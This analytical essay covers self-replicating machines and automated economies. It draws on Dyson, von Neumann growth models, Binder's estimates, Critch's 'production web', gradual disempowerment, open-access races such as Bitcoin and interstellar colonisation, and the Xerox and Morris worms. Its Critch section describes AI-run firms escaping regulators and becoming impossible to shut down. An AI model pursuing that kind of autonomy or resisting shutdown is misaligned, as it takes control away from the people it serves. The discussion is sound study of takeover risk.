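The physicist Freeman Dyson explained the attraction of self-reproducing industry in a 1970 lecture, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes. In one of his thought experiments, a small desert machine would build copies of itself mainly from the silicon and aluminium in ordinary rock, take moisture from the air and run on sunlight. It would produce electricity and the cables to deliver it. Its descendants could easily supply a hundred times as much power as the United States then produced.

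Dyson wanted the machine to copy itself because solar energy was already clean and abundant but the equipment to collect it cost too much. If the equipment made more of itself, the owner would need only a prototype, some land and sunshine; "the rest comes free".

He also imagined a company selling developing countries an "egg machine" that would grow within a few years into a complete set of basic industries, with transport and communications. The company would guarantee the result only if the buyer kept people out of the construction area until the system had finished growing. During those years the machines would make only more industry, and the country would wait for the benefits.

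In 1972 Dyson predicted that this technology would remove the purely economic difficulties of rich and poor nations. He assumed that people would always control the programs, but warned that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". By 1979, according to *More Recent Developments*, he was asking whether such machines might override conventional economics, since they seemed to provide "something for nothing".

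The egg's descendants would specialise, as an animal's cells do, so none of them could reproduce alone. In 1995 Lackner and Wendt proposed a similar colony of specialised machines, called auxons, that would turn dirt and air into more solar cells and more auxons. Dyson, Lackner and Wendt all imagined a single designer, but a colony would work just as well if separate companies had built the digger, the smelter and the assembly robot and sold them to one another.

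### Steel and machines

To see how such a group grows, suppose there is only one kind of machine, which in a year can either make 4 tonnes of steel or assemble 2 new machines. Each new machine takes 2 tonnes of steel. Assume for now that ore, power and land are free.

Someone with 100 machines has to divide them between making steel and assembling new machines. If 50 make steel, they produce 200 tonnes a year, exactly enough for the 100 machines that the other 50 can assemble. If 60 make steel, the remaining 40 can assemble only 80 machines, and 80 tonnes of steel are left over. The even split is therefore best, and it yields 100 new machines a year. If 10% of the old machines wear out in that time, the total rises to 190, an increase of 90%.

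Now suppose that a share c of all machine time goes to making things for people, and the machines divide the rest of their time evenly as before. Then

annual growth = (1 − c) − 0.1

| Share of machine time that serves people | Annual growth | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 13 months |
| 1% | 89% | 13 months |
| 50% | 40% | 25 months |
| 80% | 10% | 7 years |
| 90% | 0 | never |

Von Neumann also found how to calculate the fastest possible growth for an economy with any number of goods. Every good has to satisfy the same balance:

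output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out equipment + new equipment + consumption

If every industry grows at the same rate g, the balance for all of them at once is

x = Ax + Dx + gKx + f

Here x lists the output of each industry and f lists what people consume. A, D and K are tables of the materials, replacements and equipment that each industry needs per unit of output. g is largest when f is zero and the industries are in one particular mixture, which economists call the von Neumann ray. In the steel example, that mixture is half steelmaking and half assembly.

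The fastest growth therefore leaves nothing for people, but those seeking profit could still have a reason to aim for it. *Even if workers could live on air* (2014) points out that when wages are zero, the maximum rate of growth is also the maximum rate of profit. It likens this case to an economy in which robots make robots.

Adding prices to the steel example shows why the two rates match. Suppose steel costs $1,000 a tonne and a machine costs $4,000. A machine that makes steel earns $4,000 a year. A machine that does assembly turns $4,000 of steel into two machines a year, together worth $8,000, so it also earns $4,000. After $400 of wear, the owner makes $3,600 on a $4,000 machine, or 90%. An owner who looks only at profit will therefore use the machines just as someone would who wanted them to multiply as fast as possible. People can still use the machines for other work, but they have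 to pay at least $4,000 a year for each one they divert from making more machines.

### How fast real industry could double

Governments' input-output tables record what every industry buys from every other, which makes it possible to do this sum for a whole country. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) applied von Neumann's method to the US tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries. He assumed that AI and robots could do every job at a competitive price, and that production methods otherwise stayed the same. Under these assumptions, the economy's output would double about once a year if it reinvested everything, and every 20 months if it reinvested half.

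Binder's technical post, *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, puts the maximum growth rate between 0.59 and 0.95 a year, or a doubling every 9 to 14 months, depending on how many hours a week the factories run. These figures account for wear, construction delays and more expensive mining. He notes that they are consistent with earlier estimates that assume full automation, including one that Davidson and Hadshar published in 2025.

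Today's economy grows far more slowly because a new factory is no use without workers to run it. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots remove this limit because factories can make them. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works around the clock in place of people who cost $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks.

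Binder's fastest-growing economy mostly makes machinery, materials, energy and factories. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* explains that consumer goods drop out without being removed by hand, because manufacturers don't use them as inputs. More goods drop out once machines replace the staff. A mining company that buys lunch for its workers currently counts the lunch as a cost of producing ore. Without workers, it would no longer need the lunches, the drivers' cabs or much of the office space.

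The change would take several years even if suitable AI arrived tomorrow. Electricity generation, for example, would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* describes investors diverting part of the existing economy's output into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. A larger initial investment would let this sector overtake the rest of the economy sooner but wouldn't change the sector's long-run growth rate.

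Some people expect much faster growth than Binder calculates. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week. In the three phases they describe, AI first directs human workers, then autonomous replicators take over, and finally machines build things atom by atom. Doubling every week for a year would make industry about 4.5 million billion times larger, so growth at that speed would have to be brief.

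Others think Binder is too optimistic. One reader of his post suspected that advanced computer chips would slow the growth of everything else, because they depend on a very complicated industry with long lead times. Binder thinks chips are too small a share of the total for that. He does expect cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and an economy that ran on solar and nuclear power would double closer to every two years than every year. All these figures are upper limits on the speed of growth rather than forecasts. Binder judged that the AI systems of August 2026 were not close to doing every job.

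### Economies with nobody at the end

*Ascended Economy?* (Scott Alexander, 2016) describes how people might drop out of such an economy. It begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers need wages and the chief executive wants a yacht. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice.

The company then replaces its inventor with a design program, its workers with robots and its chief executive with software that runs the business. An investment fund run by an algorithm buys the shares. Eventually the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each of these changes raises profits. If every company made the same changes, the economy could go on building mines, roads and factories. Alexander thinks such an economy would be "utterly pointless".

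He reduces the idea to two companies. One makes mining robots from steel, the other uses mining robots to produce steel, and each accepts the other's product as payment. They could keep trading and expanding even if no one else wanted steel or robots.

Alexander then raises an objection to his own idea. The first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to those companies, and so on. Nobody wants a closed loop, so nobody will pay to set one up, and it could arise only by accident. He suggests this might happen if there were a hundred layers of companies, each slightly wrong about what the layer below it wanted. If each layer kept 99% of the original purpose, for instance, only about 37% would remain after a hundred layers. He says he doesn't know whether a real economy could close a loop this way.

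His history of companies seems right, but it doesn't rule out loops in which industries help produce their own inputs, because the economy is already full of them. Steelworks buy machinery made of steel, and the factories that build generators run on electricity. Input-output tables largely record such loops. Supply chains could come to reproduce themselves without anyone financing a new loop, if the existing loops stopped needing people and then kept running as the share of output leaving them shrank.

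Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a more detailed story about what he calls the "production web":

1. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that studies a firm's cash flow, work and messages and recommends decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their jobs.
2. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.
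3. The most automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another, and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can soon operate without supplies from anyone else.
4. Software and robots replace most of the remaining employees, who receive generous payments.
5. The firms switch to digital currencies because banks run by people are too slow, and regulators can no longer follow the transactions. Goods are so cheap that it is hard to convince a court that anyone has suffered harm.
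6. People eventually realise that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival, but by then they depend on the firms and can't shut them down. The firms gradually use up things that machines can do without, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another the banks automate instead of falling behind, and countries with strict rules loosen them after watching less strict countries boom. The ending stays the same because competition pushes every version toward it. He compares this to a group of people walking to a restaurant, who will get there even if one of them wanders off and someone else takes the lead.

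The weak point in Critch's story is the step from automation to firms that ignore everyone. Critch says that the firms' real objectives are opaque, because developers tuned the software to whatever made businesses productive. But software that served shareholders would automate and trade just as much, and then pay them the profits as dividends. So his story needs either software with the wrong goals or shareholders who have lost control of it. They could lose control gradually. A board that reviews every large decision may lose deals to faster rivals, and so let the software act without its approval. Each board might regret this and still not want to be the first to resume its reviews.

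*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) gives a reason people's share could fall even if the software worked as intended. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income. People can buy most of what the economy produces because they are paid for their work. If machines did the work, wages would shrink towards nothing and, unless governments redistributed income on an unprecedented scale, most households would have little money to bid with. In the steel example, they couldn't pay $4,000 for a year of a machine's time.

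This also explains why industry has served people fairly reliably so far. An industry that needs workers has to feed and house them, much as a microbe keeps making a product that helps it grow. When the industry no longer needs workers, serving people slows its growth, as mevalonic acid slowed the growth of engineered bacteria.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich through investments or state benefits but control a shrinking share of the economy. Eventually, almost all economic activity might go into computing for purposes unrelated to people. In *absolute disempowerment*, automated firms bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues also expect firms and individuals to stop investing in human skills as soon as automation looks likely. That would make it harder to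 change course later, because fewer people would know how to do the work.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that accounts like this include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people who lose their income and influence usually organise. This is a good objection to any claim that the outcome is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues had expected some resistance, but thought that automated companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Binder points out that even if one US state banned the robots, the factories could move to a neighbouring state, which would collect the profits.

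### Who would buy the output

Zachary Bartsch argues in *Self-Replicating Machines* (2023) that the need to trade would slow the growth of self-replicating machines. Such machines need energy, transport and materials, and unless they take these by force, they have to sell things in order to buy them. A machine that only copied itself would have to sell the copies or run out of supplies. It would therefore have to spend some of its time making things that people want.

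This is convincing for a single factory surrounded by a human economy. But in a footnote, Bartsch leaves aside machines that trade with other machines. He expects such machines would largely ignore us.

The accounts of the steel example show how that could work. Suppose that one firm owns the 50 machines that make steel and another owns the 50 that do the assembling:

- The steel firm sells 200 tonnes to the assembly firm for $200,000.
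- The assembly firm builds 100 machines, keeps 50 and sells the other 50 to the steel firm for $200,000.
- After wear, each firm has 95 machines instead of 50.

The same $200,000 has gone from one firm to the other and back, and neither firm has needed a human customer. So a group of firms that makes all its own inputs doesn't have to sell to outsiders, unless it needs their land or ore.

The objection is stronger when applied to the owners. Each firm is worth $180,000 more at the end of the year, and its owners can take that out and spend it. They could hire out some of the machines to build houses. A reader of Binder's post made this point by asking who would buy a car every other day. Another reader replied that automated factories on an alien planet could double every month whether or not the local animals wanted the products. The first reader answered, reasonably, that he had meant an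 economy that people still controlled. Someone then suggested that the people in control might want weapons, or to remake the world to suit an ideology, and neither project has an upper limit.

Owners with ordinary tastes also have a reason to delay consumption. Suppose two people start with the same number of machines. The first devotes half of the machine time to human wants, the second devotes only 1%, and both use the rest to build more machines. The first owner provides more for people for 13 years, but after that the second does, because 1% of a much larger network is more than half of a small one. An owner who cares about people could therefore sensibly reinvest almost everything for 13 years. But the owner would then have the same reason to wait another 13, and so might postpone consumption indefinitely without ever deciding against it.

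Competition adds to the pressure to reinvest output rather than give it to people. After ten years, a network that gives people nothing would be 21 times the size of one that started at the same size but gave people half its output. In Binder's similar example, after two years a country that reinvests everything has about twice the output of one that reinvests half. If the larger country can threaten the smaller one, both have a reason to cut consumption.

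But giving people a small share of output is hardly a competitive disadvantage. A network that gave people 1% of its machine time would be only 5% smaller after ten years than one that gave them nothing. By then it would have grown about 580-fold, so its 1% would be almost six times the machine time of the whole original network. Competition may well eliminate owners who give away half their output, but it would take a very long time to eliminate those who give away a hundredth. The human share is therefore more likely to reach zero because nobody claims it than because competition eliminates it.

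That could happen if the owners were themselves companies or funds. Alexander suggests that people must always be the "stockholders of last resort", but asks whether this is right. Suppose two automated firms each own 90% of the other, and people own the remaining 10% of both. If the first firm pays a $100 dividend, people receive $10 and the second firm receives $90. If both firms keep paying out what they receive, people get another $9 from the second firm and eventually the whole $100. So Alexander's suggestion holds as long as the firms pay dividends. But the firms also hold 90% of each other's votes. If they both vote to reinvest everything, their human shareholders get nothing and can't change the policy.

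A reinvestment rule could also outlast its purpose. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research. He isn't very worried, because an entity with 0.1% of the world's money would have only 0.1% of the influence, but that share could grow. If the charity earned 90% a year and reinvested all of it while everyone else's money grew at 40%, it would have as much as everyone else combined after about 23 years. Paying mathematicians would slow its growth, so the fastest-growing version would be one whose founder told it to build up its funds first and died without telling it when to stop.

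The law makes this kind of neglect less likely. Property usually passes to heirs, or to the state if there are none, and either can change the rule. Governments can tax the network and spend the money on people. Landowners and mine owners can charge for access and spend what they receive, though this doesn't apply to resources that nobody owns. Kulveit and colleagues think the state is a less dependable safeguard than it looks, because a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little need to please its citizens. Like Binder, they compare this to countries that depend on oil revenue.

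### Signs of it so far

A business could also pay for itself without belonging to a closed group. In 2016 Alexander sketched a ride-hailing app that took payment in bitcoin, kept a small cut and offered part of it to anyone who supplied the computing power to run it. The app would keep running even if the government arrested the programmer. But it would last only as long as drivers and passengers liked it, so it would be useful to people even if nobody controlled it.

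Physical machines could in principle do the same. If Binder's $30,000 robot kept its earnings of $30 an hour and had no running costs, it could buy another robot every six weeks. But as robots multiplied, they would push down the wage for their work. At $3 an hour, the next purchase would take about 14 months. Growth that depends on human customers therefore slows as the number of robots rises, and machines would avoid this only by trading mainly with one another.

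Programs have occasionally formed loops with each other by accident. Alexander mentions two pricing programs that together raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million. But these programs only had to change a number, and a steelworks can't run unless someone delivers the ore.

Binder's impression in 2026 was that AI systems were still poor at running businesses. He compared watching Claude, Anthropic's AI model, run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand. His attempts to automate his own job had also failed, although researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Even a profitable store would be little evidence of aggregate replication if people made its stock and computers. A better test would measure whether an AI-run business could cover all its costs, including computing and any human help, and how much of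 what it bought came from other automated firms.

Robot production measures more directly how close industry is to making its own workers. According to Deloitte, annual sales of new industrial robots have stayed at about 500,000 since 2021. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot production as a whole doubles about every three years. Manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, but output had been doubling every six months. At that rate, it would reach 500,000 a year in another two and a half years. Epoch AI estimates that a shortage of precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, would then limit production unless their makers had expanded.

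## Competition for resources that nobody owns

Landowners and mine owners can charge automated firms for access, but nobody owns the fish on the high seas or the planets of other stars, so whoever reaches them first can take them without paying. Competition for such resources can use up most of their value. The competitors may buy all their equipment from ordinary human suppliers, so this route doesn't need a self-sufficient group of firms like Critch's production web.

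### Why the gain disappears

Economists call a resource *open access* if anyone may take from it. In 1954 the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon used this idea to explain why fishermen stay poor beside rich fishing grounds. New boats keep arriving until fishing pays no better than other work.

Suppose that it costs $20,000 a year to run a boat on a certain lake, and that with n boats on the lake, each boat's yearly catch is worth

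$100,000 − $1,000 × n

| Boats | Catch per boat | Total catch | Total cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | $60,000 | $2.4 million | $0.8 million | $1.6 million |
| 80 | $20,000 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | 0 |

An owner of the lake would run 40 boats, because that number gives the largest profit. If the lake is open to all, boats keep coming until there are 80. Together they catch a third less fish than 40 boats would, and their income only just covers the cost of boats, fuel and labour. None of the captains has made a mistake. The 41st boat brings in $59,000, and its captain has no reason to care that it costs each of the other 40 boats $1,000.

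### Bitcoin mining

Miners of the digital currency Bitcoin compete in a similar way for a fixed number of prizes. They use computers to compete to add the next block of payments to a shared record, and the winner receives new coins. The only way to win is to find, by trial and error, a number that solves a puzzle, so a miner's chance of winning is its share of the total computing power. Every 2,016 blocks, the software adjusts the puzzle's difficulty to keep blocks about ten minutes apart. If every miner doubled its machines, blocks would come faster for a week or so, and then the puzzle would become twice as hard. Each miner would then earn the same as before but pay twice as much for electricity.

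The reward has been 3.125 bitcoin per block since April 2024, or about 450 bitcoin a day. Asianet Newsable's *Bitcoin Mining Faces A Shakeout* gives a price of $58,400 per bitcoin for the end of June 2026. At that price, miners together earn about $26 million a day, plus fees. Joining them is profitable as long as a new miner's share of this money exceeds the cost of earning it.

From January 2009 to July 2010, when the coins were worth almost nothing, all Bitcoin mining together used only 4.74 megawatt-hours of electricity, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Blockchain Network Sustainability Index*. Recent estimates are enormously higher:

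- The University of Cambridge reported 138 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year in 2025, about 0.5% of the world's electricity use.
- Preliminary Cambridge figures in TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* put the annual rate at about 190 TWh in December 2025. At that rate, the miners get through 4.74 megawatt-hours in less than a second.
- In September 2026, 21shares' *Myth* gave about 151 TWh and credited Cambridge's daily index. 21shares sells Bitcoin funds.

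The last two figures differ partly because the 190 TWh comes largely from a survey of miners with just over half of the computing power, while the index is a model. But miners have also been leaving. According to a CoinShares report described by Asianet Newsable, listed miners spent an average of $75,500 in cash to mine each bitcoin in the second quarter of 2026, well above the price. CoinShares, an investment firm, also estimated that a megawatt of power earned about three times as much profit from AI work as from mining. One company stopped mining in June and others were winding down. Open-access theory predicts this too, since users should leave when taking the resource costs more than it earns.

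More efficient mining machines haven't reduced Bitcoin's total electricity use. According to 21shares, the network's computing power grew about sixfold between 2021 and 2025 while its electricity use doubled. Each unit of electricity therefore produced about three times as much computing, but miners still added about 144 blocks a day.

The survey and the departures are better evidence that spending follows the reward than Cambridge's index is. The index is weak evidence because it assumes that miners run only profitable hardware (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, *Methodology*). The Centre also revised the index in 2023 because it had sometimes overestimated electricity consumption (Neumueller 2023, *Bitcoin electricity consumption*).

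Bitcoin's defenders reply that the electricity keeps the currency secure. Neumueller, Pieters and colleagues agree in *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* that its security depends on this race. To rewrite past payments reliably, an attacker would need more computing power than all the honest miners together, so each new honest machine makes an attack more expensive. This is a real benefit that the 80th boat on the lake doesn't provide. However, nobody chose how secure the currency should be. If the price of bitcoin halves, miners switch machines off, whether or not attackers have become weaker.

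Bitcoin mining machines don't copy themselves, and their owners can unplug them. Bitcoin therefore shows only that competitors can spend most of a prize's value trying to win it while people still control every machine.

### Stay or move on

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) describes colonists that replicate as they spread between the stars. A "seed" lands at an "oasis", such as a star with useful planets, builds up an industry there and launches more seeds. Tipler's probes would do much the same, but Hanson asked which colonists would end up in front in a race.

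He assumed that nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so the first seed to land gets it. He also assumed that colonists differ in what they value, or come to differ, that each colony acts on its own wishes, and that technology has stopped improving. Finally, he assumed that the expansion has gone on for so long that only the fastest lineages remain at its edge.

Each colony has to choose how long to stay. A longer stay lets it build more seeds, but they leave later. In simplified form, the number of seeds that survive the trip is

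G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources that the colony has gathered by the time it launches, C is the cost of a seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. If G is above 1 at the frontier, a colony can leave a little earlier, still replace itself, and pull ahead of its neighbours. Its descendants then become the frontier. This continues until G has fallen to 1, when each colony launches just enough seeds for one to get through.

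For example, suppose oases are 10 light-years apart, seeds fly at half the speed of light, and one seed in 100 survives. A colony has enough resources for 100 seeds after 60 years, and its resources grow tenfold every 40 years.

| What the colony does | Years per hop | Delay after 1,000 hops |
|---|---|---|
| Puts everything into 100 seeds and leaves | 80 | none |
| Spends 1% on its residents, then launches 100 seeds | 80.17 | 175 years |
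| Spends half on its residents, then launches 100 seeds | 92 | 12,000 years |
| Stays until it can launch 1,000 seeds | 120 | 40,000 years |

An automated network on Earth could give people 1% of its machine time and hardly fall behind. At Hanson's frontier, a lineage that gives up the same 1% eventually loses its place, because the first to arrive takes the whole oasis and a delay of 175 years is more than two generations. Colonies that spend on other things therefore disappear from the frontier, leaving only those that spend everything on spreading, even if nobody wants that outcome.

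Colonists who fall behind find the best oases occupied. If they still have their ancestors' preferences, they use what remains to try to catch up. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks, which stand for resources that can't support fast growth. He suggests that such a wave might have passed us long ago, which would explain why we see so much unused matter and starlight. But the model also predicts a visible "wall" of colonisation somewhere, perhaps very far away, and astronomers haven't found one.

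Hanson admitted that he had left out many factors that could change the result, including coordination between colonies and slower waves of colonists with other preferences. A decade later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. He also thought the colonists could find value and happiness in their hard lives. If the colonists are people who want more colonies, their seeds are not unproductive replicators.

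### What competition leaves out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was less hopeful about the inner lives of the winners. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he imagined a time when people could copy and edit minds like computer files. In one scenario, minds hand over more and more of their functions to standard modules that perform them better, until nothing conscious remains. In another, minds stay conscious but do only repetitive work, because those that spend time on humour, love, games or art lose out to those that don't.

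Bostrom argued that such pleasures might not survive, even though evolution produced them, because they may have been an advantage only in past conditions. A joke or a dance may have shown other people that someone was clever or healthy, but a future employer could inspect a mind directly and more efficiently. The selection formula for workers and idlers also applies here, but c now covers everything an agent does for its own sake. The result could be a huge and sophisticated economy containing nobody whose welfare matters.

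Bostrom's remedy was a *singleton*, a single top-level authority that no rival could overrule, and he thought that under some conditions only this would work. A singleton might be a world government, but it could also be a set of universal rules that were reliably enforced. It could tax agents that did nothing but compete and subsidise those that lived worthwhile lives, so that competition no longer favoured the first group.

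A singleton would end the race by removing independent competitors, but no competitor could then restrain its rulers. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) accepted that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He favoured a good one because it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers might not. People who doubt that a good singleton is achievable have reason to look for a remedy that needs less control.

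### Spreading first and living later

Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-term future, argues that space colonists can have goals beyond expansion and still expand as fast as those who have no other goal. He imagines two neighbouring civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. One wants to fill other star systems with happy people, and the other wants only to expand. The first can also spread as fast as possible, and wait to create those people until there is nowhere left to go.

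The extra instructions would barely slow a probe. An interstellar probe already has to carry an enormous amount of information for navigation and manufacturing. Shulman guesses that instructions for what to do afterwards might add a billionth to this and slow the probe by perhaps a trillionth, since most of its mass isn't data. Over 10 billion light-years, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year. Chance events on the way would affect its arrival time far more. Promising to spend on residents later would therefore avoid the delay that such spending causes at every stop in Hanson's race, and add almost none of its own.

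The race also has to end, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach and even the fastest probes can get to only a limited number. As the empty places fill up, burning another star's resources to go slightly faster gains less and less. If there were always more empty space ahead, even a speed advantage of one part in a trillion would eventually decide the race, and the time to use resources for anything else might never come.

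Shulman and Hanson differ mainly over whether the colonists' aims survive copying. Hanson assumes that values vary or mutate enough for selection to work on them, while Shulman expects a civilisation to fix its aims before launch and keep them. If each copy has a chance u of losing the original aim, the share of lineages that still have it after n copies is

(1 − u)^n

Crossing the galaxy in hops of 10 light-years takes about 10,000 successive copies. If one copy in a thousand loses the aim, only about one lineage in 22,000 still has it at the far side. If one copy in ten million loses it, 99.9% of lineages still have it. These error rates are invented, but they show how much the aim's survival depends on accurate copying.

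Selection won't preserve the aim, because a seed that has lost it travels just as well. The facts that Hintze's language models carried decayed for the same reason. Shulman answers that computers can compare several copies and correct the errors far better than living things can. This is a good answer for random errors, but it is less reassuring if colonists can reconsider their aims and change them on purpose, because error correction can't stop them from wanting something else.

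Fewer rounds of copying would help in either case. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's short hops involve many generations, which gives selection time to act, whereas settlers who travel very long distances at a time need only a few. With ten rounds instead of 10,000, even an error rate of one in a thousand per copy would leave 99% of the lineages with their original aim.

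Hanson later moved partway towards Shulman's conclusion. In his 2008 chapter he wrote that a lineage could stay competitive for a long time while leaving a few settlers at oases far behind the frontier, because selection against this is weak. Those settlers could fill the region again, and would be hard to dislodge because an invasion would use more resources than it gained. He expected their way of life to depend on somewhat arbitrary choices made by the passing colonists, so the race alone doesn't determine what fills the space behind it.

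Shulman's argument is convincing about what a careful civilisation could do, but it doesn't apply to a careless one. If some of the first seeds have no worthwhile aims, they will still keep whatever they reach. They would also be hard to tell apart from seeds with worthwhile aims until the race ends, because both kinds turn everything they find into more seeds.

### Owners and agreed limits

People can also change what the race rewards. Ethereum, another digital currency, used to depend on a mining race like Bitcoin's. In September 2022 its developers and users changed the rules in an event known as the Merge. Participants now lock up coins as a deposit. The software chooses who adds the next block by a lottery that favours larger deposits, so buying more computers no longer improves anyone's chances.

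Ethereum now uses about 7.87 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, more than 99.9% less than just before it switched from mining to deposits, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New report maps Ethereum's climate footprint with new precision*. The December 2025 estimate for Bitcoin is about 24,000 times higher. Ethereum's participants still compete, and their total deposits have grown considerably, but they can get their deposits back, whereas miners can't recover the electricity they use. The switch also answers part of the claim that Bitcoin's electricity use provides security, because Ethereum is secured in another way. The switch worked because nearly all the important participants adopted the new rule together. Miners who refused could keep the old system running, but only with a much less valuable currency.

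The cod fishery off Newfoundland had an owner and agreed limits, but it still collapsed. In 1977 Canada took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of its coast and limited the catch. Its scientists then overestimated the number of cod, and ministers were reluctant to cut the quotas when the estimates fell. An international body set quotas for the part of the fishing ground outside the 200-mile line, but a member could object and choose its own, as the European Community did in the late 1980s. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, putting about 30,000 people out of work, and three decades later cod numbers were still far below their earlier level.

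Both weaknesses would be worse between the stars, where news of a breach could take years to arrive and a rival could fly past the boundary. Hanson's 2008 chapter suggests that the time to act is limited. While the home system is still growing and inventing quickly, it can send later and better ships to overtake colonists who break the rules. Once progress slows, colonists with a long enough lead can no longer be caught. Bostrom's authority, and any system of property rights meant to bind the fastest colonists, would therefore have to exist before those colonists left.

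## Software that copied itself further than its makers intended

Self-copying programs have travelled between computers since the early 1970s. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes an early one called Creeper, which moved around the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. A later version sometimes copied itself as well as moving, and a companion program called Reaper searched the network for the copies and shut them down.

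Two accidents with such programs happened over the next two decades. In both cases, somebody had written a program to copy itself and included a limit on the copying, but the limit failed.

### The Xerox worms

John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, which had more than 100 Alto computers on one network. Many of them did nothing at night except test their own memory. Shoch and Hupp wanted to use them as one large computer, so they wrote programs they called worms, after the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. A *worm* runs by itself and sends working copies of itself to other machines, whereas a *virus* attaches itself to another program.

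Each worm consisted of several segments, running on different Altos. Every segment carried a number that set how many machines the worm should occupy. The segments sent one another regular reports, and if one fell silent the others replaced it:

1. A segment asked another Alto whether it was idle.
2. If the answer was yes, the segment asked that Alto to restart over the network.
3. The Alto loaded a copy of the worm from the segment and joined in.

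A worm couldn't take over a busy machine. Shoch and Hupp also left out the software needed to write to a disk, so that no worm could damage anyone's files.

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running to test this mechanism. By morning, dozens of Altos had crashed. When somebody restarted one, it ran its memory test briefly, loaded the worm and crashed again. The building was large, nobody could tell which machines were still running the worm, and some of the machines that might be were behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this, so they had a separate program that could send a message telling every worm on the network to stop. It stopped the worm, but 100 dead machines were left around the building. The incident was mostly just embarrassing, though people had to walk to the crashed Altos because they couldn't be restarted over the network.

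Shoch and Hupp suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that each new segment crashed as it started. If they were right, the program did its damage by trying to reach its size limit, not by growing out of control. The surviving segments counted too few members, started a copy on another machine, lost it and tried again, so the number of working segments stayed small. In von Neumann's scheme, a machine whose offspring can't reproduce is a dead end, but here the parents kept running, and each failed copy crashed another computer.

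A worm could also outgrow its limit without any mutation, because copies that worked correctly could still have wrong information about how many copies existed. Suppose a worm has two segments, at opposite ends of a network cable, and somebody disconnects the repeater between them. Each segment stops receiving messages from the other, treats it as dead and starts a replacement. When the repeater is reconnected, there are two worms of two segments each. If a later break separates the segments of either worm, the same thing can happen again.

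Shoch and Hupp responded by making the segments exchange more information. A segment that kept missing the others' reports would shut itself down, on the assumption that it was the faulty one. They also wrote a "worm watcher", a separate program that could shrink or stop any worm that grew too large. After the first tests, the worms ran without trouble for weeks at a time, and one ran for over a month. The worms displayed a cartoon for people arriving at work, gave users wake-up calls, split up the work of drawing an animation, and tested the network connections of up to 120 machines.

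These worms kept doing their jobs, unlike the bacteria that stopped making mevalonic acid. A segment that did no work would not have spread any faster, because the worm stopped adding machines once it had enough.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, wrote a worm in the autumn of 1988 to demonstrate how poor the internet's security was, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction. The worm had no other purpose, and Morris designed it to use very little of a computer's time so that it could spread widely without anyone noticing.

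Morris had the worm check whether a computer already had a copy, because many copies would have slowed the computer down and made the worm easier to detect. He worried that other programmers would protect their computers by making them falsely report a copy, so he had the worm install itself anyway every seventh time it got that response. He released it on 2 November from a computer at MIT to hide that it came from Cornell, and soon found that it was reinfecting machines much faster than he had expected.

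The court says that Morris underestimated how often a computer would be asked. The exception to his rule had a larger effect than that suggests, because it removed the ceiling on growth. Suppose that a copy makes v visits to infected computers before somebody shuts down the computer it is running on, which erased the worm. On average it leaves

v / 7

extra copies behind. The number of copies therefore keeps growing whenever v is more than 7, even after the worm has reached every computer it can infect. People shut down these computers about once every week or two, which left plenty of time for seven visits. One machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell in seven and a half hours. If every one had got through, the one-in-seven rule would have left about 32 copies on it by breakfast. Had Morris chosen one in seventy, there would have been only three by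 then, but the total would still have grown if each copy made more than seventy visits in its lifetime.

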